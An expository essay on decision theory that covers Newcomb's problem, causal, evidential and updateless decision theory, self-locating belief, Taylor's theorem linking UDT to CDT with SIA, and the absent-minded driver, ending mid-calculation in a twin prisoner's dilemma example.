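# Logical updatelessness, simulated agents and the limits of Cartesian decision theory

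## Predictors, policies and the Cartesian picture of an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. Most textbook models place the agent outside its world, so that the two interact only through the agent's actions and observations. This is accurate enough for a chess program, but not when something in the world predicts what the agent will do and acts on that prediction. One can sometimes reformulate such a problem to put the agent outside its world again. This fails when the prediction is a calculation that the agent could also do, and in some of those cases the agent does better by choosing as if it had never done the calculation.

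### Newcomb's problem and three answers to it

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The contents of the boxes are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

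| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let dollars stand in for utility, and let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change p. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes, and a good predictor will have left the opaque one empty.

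Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through the case of a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Given that the agent one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

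EDT and CDT disagree only about whether an agent's own act should count as evidence about the box. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses s for whatever the agent cannot see, here the content of the opaque box. If V(a, s) is the payoff of act a when the hidden fact is s, EDT maximises the sum over s of P(s | a) × V(a, s). CDT maximises the same sum with P(s) in place of P(s | a).

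Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. When criticised for ending up poor, two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. They can also point to cases where evidential decision theory (EDT) looks foolish. Suppose a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is then evidence of infection, so EDT advises against it, even though it doesn't cause infection.

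Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the agent to think of itself as a program, and to ask what would follow if that program returned this output on this input, wherever anyone runs it. A predictor who runs the program gets the same output the agent does. In Dai's revised version the program chooses a whole policy, that is, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities of actions) for each observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets this out as a formula. Each policy f gets the score

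EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the program implements f. The program does all this scoring before any input arrives. Afterwards it only looks up what the best policy prescribes for the input it has received. That best policy is the *ex ante* optimal one: it has the highest expected utility judged before any observation. A UDT agent follows it without first updating on what it sees.

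In Newcomb's problem the agent always sees the same two boxes, so there are only two deterministic policies to score. With the 99% predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as under EDT. UDT and EDT differ when the agent sees something informative before it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher a variant in which both boxes are clear, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent who saw the million would take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs foresees that, so this agent finds the large box empty and gets only $1,000. Judged in advance, the policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000, so a UDT agent leaves it even when it can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares,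 whose own theory also recommends this, grant that most people think two-boxing is rational here. They reply that the agents willing to leave the $1,000 are almost the only ones who ever find the large box full.

Judging in advance does not by itself produce one-boxing. Suppose the predictor works from a sample of the agent's DNA taken at birth. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, a CDT agent who plans ahead at any time after that will still plan to two-box, because the plan cannot affect the sample. UDT one-boxes because M lets the prediction vary with the policy, however long ago the prediction was made. Much of the difficulty in the harder cases also comes from M, and Dai did not explain how to compute it. He assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities,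 and called handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

### The player and the game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the agent of the textbook models to a person playing a video game. The game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pictures. A clever enough player could hold the entire game in mind, run through every sequence of presses and pick the one with the best score. The player never has to think about their own brain, because it isn't in the game.

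The Cartesian picture is named after Descartes, who took mind and matter to be separate substances. (Demski and Garrabrant call it "dualistic".) In a Cartesian environment, the agent affects the world only through its actions and learns about it only through its observations. Formally, a function maps each action a to a probability distribution P_a over what the agent will observe, and the agent picks the action whose distribution has the highest expected utility.

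Newcomb's problem does not fit this form as it stands, because the form requires P_a and, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the story of the two boxes does not specify it. EDT uses the probabilities conditional on the act, while CDT uses the probabilities that hold when one intervenes to set the act and leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. The player at the console never faces that choice, since the game comes with its function. CDT and EDT are competing ways of supplying a function when a problem doesn't include one.

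Nor does the world supply one for any actual agent. A brain or a running program consists of the same material as its surroundings and takes up some of the room. What it will do is one more fact about the world, and it will do only one thing, so there is no second run in which to see what the other button does. It is also smaller than the world and can't hold a complete model of it. (The best-known formal account of an ideal Cartesian learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, gets round this by being uncomputable, and so has no place inside the computable worlds it models.)

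The boundary between an agent and its environment can break down in ordinary situations. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a machine that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. The temperature then depends on how much the machine computes as well as on what it does. They also describe a search program whose task was to evolve an oscillating circuit. It used the tracks on its own motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which gave it an unmodelled input channel. An environment is non-Cartesian if it responds to the agent's program or reasoning in ways that the exchange of actions and observations doesn't capture.

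One could patch the overheating case by adding a heat penalty to each action. Predictors are harder to patch because a predictor responds to the conclusion the agent will reach before the agent has acted. Soares and Fallenstein show the problem in its simplest form with two identical deterministic programs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs run in separate rooms and neither affects the other, but one cannot cooperate while the other defects, just as two working calculators cannot give different answers to the same sum. A CDT agent holds the other program's move fixed while varying its own, so some of the outcomes it compares cannot occur.

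All of this can arise with imperfect predictors. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of employers who predict how trustworthy their employees will be and parents who guess what their children intend. They add that someone predicting a computer program may be able to read its source code.

### Not knowing which copy one is

If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent's program, we can partly restore the Cartesian picture by counting the copy as the agent too. The copy's choice is then an ordinary action that causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. But this introduces a new kind of ignorance, because an agent looking at two boxes may be the one who will be paid or may be the copy. If the two have the same evidence, the agent can't work out which it is, however much it knows about how the world is laid out. Philosophers call beliefs of this sort self-locating.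 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines them as beliefs about one's position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself.

People disagree about how to assign probabilities to self-locating beliefs. The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty, which Elga (2000) discusses in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put you to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes you forget the Monday waking. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

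One answer is a half, because the coin is fair and you knew all along that you would be woken, so you have learned nothing. Elga argues for a third. You might be in one of three situations: heads on Monday, tails on Monday or tails on Tuesday. If you were told that the coin landed tails, you would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations must be equally probable. If instead you were told that it was Monday, the researchers might as well not have tossed the coin yet, because they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. A fair coin still to be tossed has an even chance of heads, so heads on Monday and tails on Monday are equally probable too. All three situations therefore have the same probability, which must be a third.

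The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the same number. It weights each situation you might be in by the expected number of times you would be in it. Heads contributes ½ × 1 wakings and tails ½ × 2, so the share of heads is 0.5 out of 1.5, or ⅓. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Self Indication Assumption* traces the rule, also called "generalised thirding", to Dennis Dieks in 1992. SIA matters here because a theorem in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) links UDT to CDT wherever a predictor runs exact copies.

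Elga notes that it is odd for your confidence in heads to drop from a half to a third on Monday, when you have received no new information and nothing has gone wrong with your mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the standard rules for updating beliefs need some amendment to handle self-locating ones, and it reports several rival amendments. A UDT agent can act without choosing among them. It scores its policies before the experiment starts, when everyone agrees that the chance of heads is a half, and adds up what each policy would earn over all the wakings.

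### Sums not yet done

The game player may not know which game is in the console, but for any given game knows exactly which presses lead to which pictures. Real reasoners, however, don't know everything that follows from what they know. For example, whether the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is even is already settled, and a short program would find the answer if it could run for long enough. Until someone computes the digit, a probability of one half seems a sensible estimate. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical or computational fact like this one, which is settled but not yet worked out. When such a fact is used in place of a coin toss, it is called a logical coin.

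Ordinary probability theory rules out that even chance because it gives every logical truth probability one. On the standard account, a rational agent already knows the digit. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent does badly if it instead starts with some guesses about mathematics and corrects them whenever it finds a proof. By an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough theory. If an agent starts from computable guesses and keeps conditioning on what it proves, its beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

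The best-developed alternative is the logical inductor, from *Logical Induction* (2016) by Garrabrant and several colleagues. It is an algorithm that keeps a price between 0 and 1 on every mathematical statement and treats the price as a probability. In each round, a slow but reliable process proves a few more theorems, and a growing collection of simple trading programs buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a given statement is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If statements of some recognisable form keep turning out true, a trader that buys them cheaply will profit until their price rises, which often happens long before any particular one is proved. If no quick method finds a pattern in the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is even" will stay near one half until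 the computation reaches the digit. The older standard for rational probabilities was that nobody could construct a set of bets on which you are certain to lose, which requires knowing every consequence of your beliefs. The inductor has to withstand only bets that someone could find with modest computation.

An agent is logically updateless if it chooses as though some mathematical facts were still unknown to it, even after it has worked them out. A UDT agent does not update on how a coin fell, and a logically updateless agent treats the parity of a digit of pi the same way. Demski and Garrabrant list logical updatelessness among the major open problems of decision theory. UDT needs a prior that already contains every possibility, and reasoning under logical uncertainty does not provide one.

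### Who simulates whom

Two situations are easily confused but need different treatment. In the first, the predictor simulates the agent. She runs a copy of its program on a mock-up of the two boxes, sees it take only the opaque box, and puts the million in that box. She needs at least as much computing power as the agent uses, and the agent needs to know only that she simulates it.

In the problem called "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor is a short program with one second to run, in which it reads the agent's source code and looks for a quick argument about what the agent will do. The agent has an hour, so it can run the predictor's program and learn what is in the opaque box before it chooses. The predictor cannot have run the agent to the end, because that run would have contained a run of the predictor, which would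 have contained a run of the agent, and so on forever. There is therefore no completed simulation that the agent might turn out to be. The agent also learned what is in the box by calculation rather than observation, so it can use that knowledge even if it follows a rule against updating on observations. Taylor names ASP as a case that the theorem about CDT and SIA does not cover.

These cases depart from the Cartesian picture to different degrees. A predictor that runs an exact copy of the agent departs least, because an agent that might be either copy still has a set of actions and observations. An approximate predictor fits the picture only if some arrangement of copies reproduces its errors, and there may not be one. Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) departs further, as do bets on a digit of pi, where the agent would have to disregard a calculation it has already done.

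## Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), proposed a way to take only the opaque box while believing that the future can't affect the past. You could base your choice on anything, even on whether the names that come to mind have an odd number of letters, so a predictor who is never wrong must be able to work out everything about you. Aaronson counts anything that can do this as another instance of you. You may therefore be the simulation, and you can't find out by pinching yourself, because the simulation does the same. Your choice can then affect what is in the box without anything travelling back in time.

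Cooper and colleagues calculate the payoffs for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so one-boxing comes out $499,500 ahead on average and a CDT agent takes one box. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation would give the same result. An agent who reasons this way thinks its act determines either the prediction or what it takes home, but not both, and it doesn't know which.

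In other problems, the credence matters a great deal, and the number of copies can depend on what the agent does. Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* identifies a class of problems in which a CDT agent can endorse the ex ante optimal policy if it sets its credences using the self-indication assumption (SIA).

### Memoryless Cartesian environments

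A memoryless Cartesian environment has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. A run begins in an initial state s₀ and stops when it reaches one of the terminal states. Three functions do the rest:

- m(s) is what the agent sees in state s.
- t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- u(s) is the utility of a terminal state s.

The agent has no memory, so its policy π depends only on the current observation, and π(a | o) is the probability that it takes action a on seeing o. The model represents a copy with two states, the predictor's simulation of the boxes and the real boxes, for which m gives the same observation. Without the copies, the model is close to a memoryless POMDP, a standard model of a machine that sees only part of its surroundings. Taylor assumes that the expected length of a run is finite for every policy.

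For a given policy, the value of a state is the utility the agent can expect from there on. In a terminal state V(s) = u(s). In any other state

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | m(s)) × Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ t(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

Q(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s this once and following π at all other steps, including later steps where the agent sees the same thing again. This is the causal part of the analysis, because the agent varies its current act and holds its other acts fixed.

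The frequency F(s) is the expected number of times a run passes through s. The SIA weight of a state, given an observation, is just that frequency:

SIA(s | o) = F(s) if m(s) = o, and 0 otherwise.

Taylor doesn't divide the weights by their total to turn them into probabilities, because a common factor makes no difference when comparing actions, and the division would be by zero for an observation that never occurs.

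A policy is *locally optimal* if, for every observation o, each action it sometimes takes maximises Σₛ SIA(s | o) × Q(s, a). An agent that follows such a policy and uses SIA to judge which state it might be in never finds a causal reason to depart from it. Taylor proved that every ex ante optimal policy, meaning one with the highest V(s₀), is locally optimal.

### The proof

If a policy π sometimes takes action a on seeing observation o, we can move a small probability ε from a to another action b at o, leave the rest of the policy unchanged, and ask how V(s₀) changes.

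Write D(s) for the rate at which V(s) changes as ε grows from zero. In a terminal state D(s) is zero. Elsewhere, V(s) can change because the agent acts differently in s itself, which happens only if m(s) = o, or because the states that follow have changed in value. So

D(s) = [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a), if m(s) = o] + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) × D(s′),

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that an agent following π goes from s to s′. Substitute the same equation for each D(s′) on the right, then again for the states after those, and so on to the end of the run. Every visit to a state where the agent sees o adds one term Q(s, b) − Q(s, a). F(s) is the expected number of visits, so starting from s₀ the total is

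D(s₀) = Σₛ SIA(s | o) × (Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)).

The right-hand side is what a CDT agent with SIA weights computes when it compares b with a. If π is not locally optimal, then for some observation it sometimes takes an action a when another action b is better, and D(s₀) is positive. Moving a little probability from a to b would then raise the ex ante value, so π was not ex ante optimal.

The two calculations agree for small policy changes, even though changing a policy alters what every copy does and a CDT agent imagines altering only one copy's action. If the change is of size ε, the chance that it makes a difference on two visits in the same run is of order ε², which is negligible next to ε. Only single deviations therefore matter to first order, and SIA adds them up with the right weights. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall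 Games*, state this as an identity in which the slope of ex ante utility in the direction of an action equals the expected number of visits times the action's CDT value under generalised thirding.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved this result before Taylor's post, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Their proof covers decision makers who forget and uses the same derivative. They called a policy that passes the local test "modified multiself consistent". Taylor extended the framework to predictors by treating their simulations as further moments at which the agent acts.

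### Opaque boxes and transparent ones

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a run starts in the simulation. If the copy takes one box, the run moves to a real room where the opaque box is full. If the copy takes both, the run moves to a real room where the opaque box is empty. All three states look the same to the agent. Let p be the probability that the policy assigns to one-boxing.

| State | SIA weight | One-boxing minus two-boxing |
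|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | +$1,000,000 |
| Real room, opaque box full | p | −$1,000 |
| Real room, opaque box empty | 1 − p | −$1,000 |

One-boxing in the simulation gains exactly $1,000,000, because the real agent then follows the same policy either way and only the contents of the box differ. The simulation and the real room each have a total weight of 1, and the weighted sum is $999,000 whatever p is. Dividing by the total weight of 2 gives $499,500, the figure Cooper and colleagues reach. Always taking one box is therefore the only locally optimal policy. Calculating directly from the start of the run gives V(s₀) = $1,000 + p × $999,000, whose slope is also $999,000. Halfers and thirders agree here because every run contains one simulated choice and one real one.

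When both boxes are transparent, the predictor needs to know what the agent would do on seeing the million, so she shows her copy a full box. To the agent, this simulation looks the same as a real room with a full box but different from one with an empty box. Let p be the probability that the agent leaves the $1,000 on seeing the million, and suppose it would take both boxes if it saw the large one empty. Leaving the $1,000 gains $1,000,000 − $1,000p in the simulation, which has weight 1, and loses $1,000 in the real room with a full box, which has weight p. The weighted total is $1,000,000 − $2,000p, which is at least $998,000. A CDT agent with SIA weights therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it sees the million.

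The EDT agent discussed earlier took both boxes because it treated seeing the money as proof that the money was there. An agent that may be the copy has no such proof. When p = 0, the agent always takes both boxes and so never sees a full box in reality. If it does see one, it must be the simulation, and it has good reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million will never see the large box empty. The weights for that observation are therefore all zero, so any behaviour in response to it passes the local test.

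### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's own example, which has no deterministic solution, shows how the weights work more clearly than either version of Newcomb's problem, both of which have one. A driver sits in a bar planning the way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and missing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember having passed one.

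Always exiting earns 0, always continuing earns 1, and tossing a coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. If the driver continues with probability c, the expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c². Its maximum is 4/3, at c = 2/3.

Now put the driver at an exit. The first exit has frequency 1 and the second has frequency c. At the first, continuing is worth 4 − 3c and exiting is worth 0. At the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. The advantage of continuing is therefore

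1 × (4 − 3c) + c × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6c.

This is positive below c = 2/3 and negative above it, so 2/3 is the only locally optimal policy as well as the best one. With c at 2/3, the driver believes there is a 60% chance that this is the first exit. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan to randomise.

Piccione and Rubinstein presented the case as a paradox because another natural way of reasoning gives a different answer. Suppose the driver, still 60% confident of being at the first exit, reconsiders the whole policy and not just the present act. Continuing with probability 1/3 now looks best, so the driver would abandon the plan made in the bar despite having learned nothing new. The only policy the driver would keep after reconsidering it this way is to continue with probability 4/9. That policy is worth about 1.19 when judged from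 the bar, less than the 1.33 of the original plan.

SIA already gives extra weight to runs in which the driver decides twice, so if changing the policy also changes both decisions, those runs are double counted. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has a simple example with the structure of Sleeping Beauty. Choosing Left pays 5 on heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each of the two wakings on tails. Before the coin lands, Left is worth 2.5 and Right is worth 2. A thirder who uses EDT values Left at (1/3) × 5 = 5/3 and Right at (2/3) × 2 × 2 = 8/3, and so chooses Right, the worse policy. A thirder who uses CDT counts the payoff from only one waking, values Right at (2/3) × 2 = 4/3 and chooses Left.

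SIA weights can mislead in another way. The trip is worth 4/3 when evaluated in the bar but 8/5 when evaluated at an exit, even though the driver was certain to reach one. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, reports Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair payment for cancelling the trip while in the bar but would refuse it on the road. A driver who decides by coin toss has a worse policy but expects even more at an exit, 5/3. So the weights are useful for comparing acts under a given policy but unreliable for comparing policies.

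Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in the same 1997 exchange that varying one act while holding the other fixed is the only correct approach, since a driver at one intersection can't determine what happens at the other. Their note *The Forgetful Passenger* repeats the general result that what is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting. Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver think of a change of mind as a one-off when identical circumstances will recur. I don't consider this a minor objection; one-boxers have always made it against CDT.

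 The theorem doesn't answer it. It guarantees only that a driver who does think this way will be content with the best policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein also imagine a computer that calculates the driver's policy at each exit and then offers a choice between running the result and replacing the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If that probability is 1/3, a driver who follows the optimal policy and believes that any earlier offer was declined values keeping the program at 8/5 and replacing it at 9/5. The offer changes the problem, so this does not show that the policy fails in the original one. A driver who installs a new program at the first exit still has it at the second, which provides a small amount of memory. Someone planning in the bar with this offer in mind would want to accept it occasionally, because accepting with a small probability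 ε at each exit raises the expected payoff by about ε/3. The theorem still holds once the offer is part of the model, but the old policy is no longer optimal.

### Policies that pass the test and are not the best

The converse of the theorem is false, as a change of payoffs shows. Suppose the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0 and the end of the highway pays 2. The best policy is always to continue, which earns 2, but "always exit" is locally optimal. A driver with that policy is certain to be at the first exit, where leaving pays 1. Continuing would lead to the second exit, where the driver would leave as usual and get 0. To get 2, the driver would have to continue at both exits, but a CDT agent considers changing its act at only one.

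The expected payoff of continuing with probability c is now 1 − c + 2c², and the advantage of continuing over exiting is 4c − 1. At c = 1/4 the driver is indifferent between the two, so this policy also passes, even though its expected payoff of 0.875 is the lowest of any available policy.

Taylor compares this to a game between players who all want the same thing. They can be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone. UDT avoids this by choosing the policy for all the copies together. Tewolde and colleagues show that CDT with generalised thirding accepts exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained maximum. A maximum must satisfy these conditions, but a minimum or a point that is neither can satisfy them too.

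Taylor had hoped that the local condition might lead to fast algorithms in some cases, since searching directly for the best policy is generally impractical. Tewolde and colleagues found mixed results. Finding the ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast on every case. One can look for a locally optimal policy by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in whatever direction raises expected utility. For many familiar problems, including the absent-minded driver, finding an approximately locally optimal policy is probably easier than solving an NP-hard problem, though probably not easy in every case. Finding the best of the locally optimal policies is also NP-hard.

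### The same result for evidential decision theory

Caspar Oesterheld set out a parallel theorem for EDT in a comment on Taylor's post. It requires a different rule for self-locating beliefs, sometimes called double halving. Under this rule, a history's probability given an observation is its ordinary probability divided by the probability that the observation occurs at least once. The number of times the observation occurs within the history makes no difference. In Sleeping Beauty, this rule gives heads a probability of one half.

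An EDT agent who sees o assumes that it takes the same action every time it sees o. Its expected utility given o has the probability of seeing o at least once as a divisor, and this is the same for every option because it can't depend on what the agent does when it sees o. The agent's choice also doesn't affect histories in which o never occurs. Maximising expected utility given o is therefore equivalent to maximising ex ante utility with the policy for all other observations held fixed, which any ex ante optimal policy does.

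This test is stricter than the causal one. In the driver problem with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, the EDT agent compares whole values of c and always continues. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every policy which passes the EDT test passes the CDT test, and they give a small game that separates them. At one kind of decision point the agent chooses L, C or R, and at another X or Y. A policy's expected payoff is

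5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y).

Always choosing C, and X at the other kind of point, earns nothing. This policy passes the CDT test because no single deviation produces the combination of L and R that pays 5. It fails the EDT test because mixing L and R evenly would earn 5/4. But always choosing R and Y earns 1 and passes both tests. To earn 5/4 from this policy, the agent must change its choices on two different observations, and the EDT test varies only one at a time.

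Oesterheld cautions that the proof assumes an act is evidence only about what the agent does when it makes the same observation. But two situations that look different can be mirror images of each other, and an EDT agent may then treat its choice in one as evidence about its choice in the other. Oesterheld cites a 2015 paper by Vincent Conitzer showing that the result fails once the agent takes such links into account.

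The belief rule and the decision theory have to match. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a halfer who treats each decision separately and faces one decision if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. At each decision, someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The halfer accepts every time, so they gain $1.10 on heads and lose $2 on tails, an average loss of 45 cents.

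Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the driver's paradox depends on thirder beliefs and disappears for halfers. Piccione and Rubinstein had thought that it survived either way. Whether it survives for halfers depends on what the driver holds fixed. A halfer with the optimal policy assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. If that probability stays fixed while the driver reconsiders the policy, continuing with probability 5/12 looks best and the paradox remains. If it changes with the policy, as it does for an EDT agent, the driver repeats the calculation made in the bar and continues with probability 2/3.

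### What the model assumes about the copy

To put Newcomb's problem in this form, we have to treat some part of the predictor's calculation as a copy of the agent, which Taylor acknowledges is a modelling decision. The decision is easy for a program that the predictor runs from start to finish, but much less clear for people. Commenters on Aaronson's post objected that a predictor who only wants to know which box someone will take might need to simulate only a small part of their brain. One added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person had read it and agreed. Aaronson replied that anything able to predict your behaviour is by definition a complete emulation of you. His conclusion follows from that definition, but a reader who doesn't accept it has no reason to think that a simple method of prediction, such as a questionnaire, could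 be a copy of them.

The copy must also see what the agent sees. If the simulated boxes had some telltale flaw, the best policy would be to take one box on seeing the flaw and both boxes otherwise. The copy would take one box, so the predictor would fill the opaque box, and the real agent would take both and leave with $1,001,000. In the transparent version, the predictor has to show the copy simulated money without the copy being able to tell that it isn't real.

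The argument for one-boxing requires the copy to care about what the real agent earns. Taylor's model builds this in by assigning utility to terminal states, and so to the run as a whole. Aaronson explicitly assumes that even a simulated "you" wants to maximise the real one's earnings. If the copy cared only about its own fate, it would gain nothing by one-boxing. The agent, unable to tell which it is, would then take both boxes to avoid losing $1,000 if it is the real one. But the copy needs to care only a little. If the agent gives the two possibilities equal weight, one-boxing has the higher expected value as long as the copy values each of the real agent's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent.

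If the policy is random, the copy and the agent must also draw their actions independently. In the model, the agent randomises afresh at every step, so we would need a different model for a predictor that could foresee the real agent's coin toss.

Many predictors meet none of these conditions exactly. Taylor wrote that it was unclear how to extend the analysis to non-Cartesian environments where logical updatelessness matters, such as agent simulates predictor (ASP).

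## Newcomb's problem when the prediction is imperfect

Most predictors make mistakes, and many would never run an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how well a CDT agent can still do by thinking that it might be simulated. They start with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and with probability 0.25 if it takes both. Ex ante, the expected payoff from one-boxing is 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and the expected payoff from two-boxing is 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000.

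A predictor can achieve 75% accuracy with an exact copy of the agent and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she ignores the agent and decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, she runs the copy and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. She is right half the time on heads and always on tails, which averages to 75%.

The agent could now be in any of three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. People disagree about the credences here as they do in Sleeping Beauty. A halfer assigns 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails, then splits the tails credence evenly between being real and being simulated, so the credence in being simulated is 1/4. Under SIA, all three positions are equally likely, so that credence is 1/3.

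| Credence in being simulated | Expected gain from one-boxing, if simulated | Expected loss from one-boxing, if real | Net advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $250,000 | $750 | $249,250 |
| 1/3 | $333,333 | $667 | $332,667 |

A CDT agent takes one box either way. Multiplying the SIA figure of $332,667 by 1.5, the average number of decisions in a run, gives the ex ante figure of $499,000, which is the difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

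The choice of credence matters only when the predictor is barely better than chance. If she runs the copy with probability q, her accuracy is ½ + q/2. An SIA agent takes one box when q × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. One-boxing becomes the better policy ex ante at the same threshold. A halfer's credence in being simulated is q/2, so a halfer takes both boxes until the accuracy reaches about 50.1%.

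The errors could also arise without the coin, if the predictor runs the copy every time and misreads the result in a quarter of cases. Halfers and thirders would then agree on a credence of one half in being simulated, and a simulated one-boxer would raise the chance of a full box by only 50 percentage points. For SIA the weighted sum is still $500,000 − $1,000 = $499,000, but the halfer's threshold drops to 50.05%. At an accuracy of 50.08%, a halfer therefore takes both boxes if the errors come from the coin and one box if they come from misreading, though the odds and payoffs are the same.

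### Which predictions a few copies can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues represent any such link with a dependence function, which describes how another part of the world varies with the agent's policy. If p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability F(p). For an exact copy F(p) = p, and for the 75% predictor F(p) = ¼ + ½p. Both are straight lines, and a single copy with added noise can reproduce them.

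Their main example is a curve. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, faces the choice on two separate awakenings, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

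F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora is the more indecisive twin. Even if Dorothea is sure to cooperate, Theodora does so on a given awakening with probability only 5/6.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, on each awakening, she ran three independent copies of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Every run would then contain six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so SIA gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. If she is real, cooperating costs her 2 whatever Theodora does. If she is simulated, her vote matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening by 2/3. That is worth 3 to Dorothea, but only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has probability F(p). The weighted advantage of cooperating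 is therefore

6 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 − 1 × 2 = 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2,

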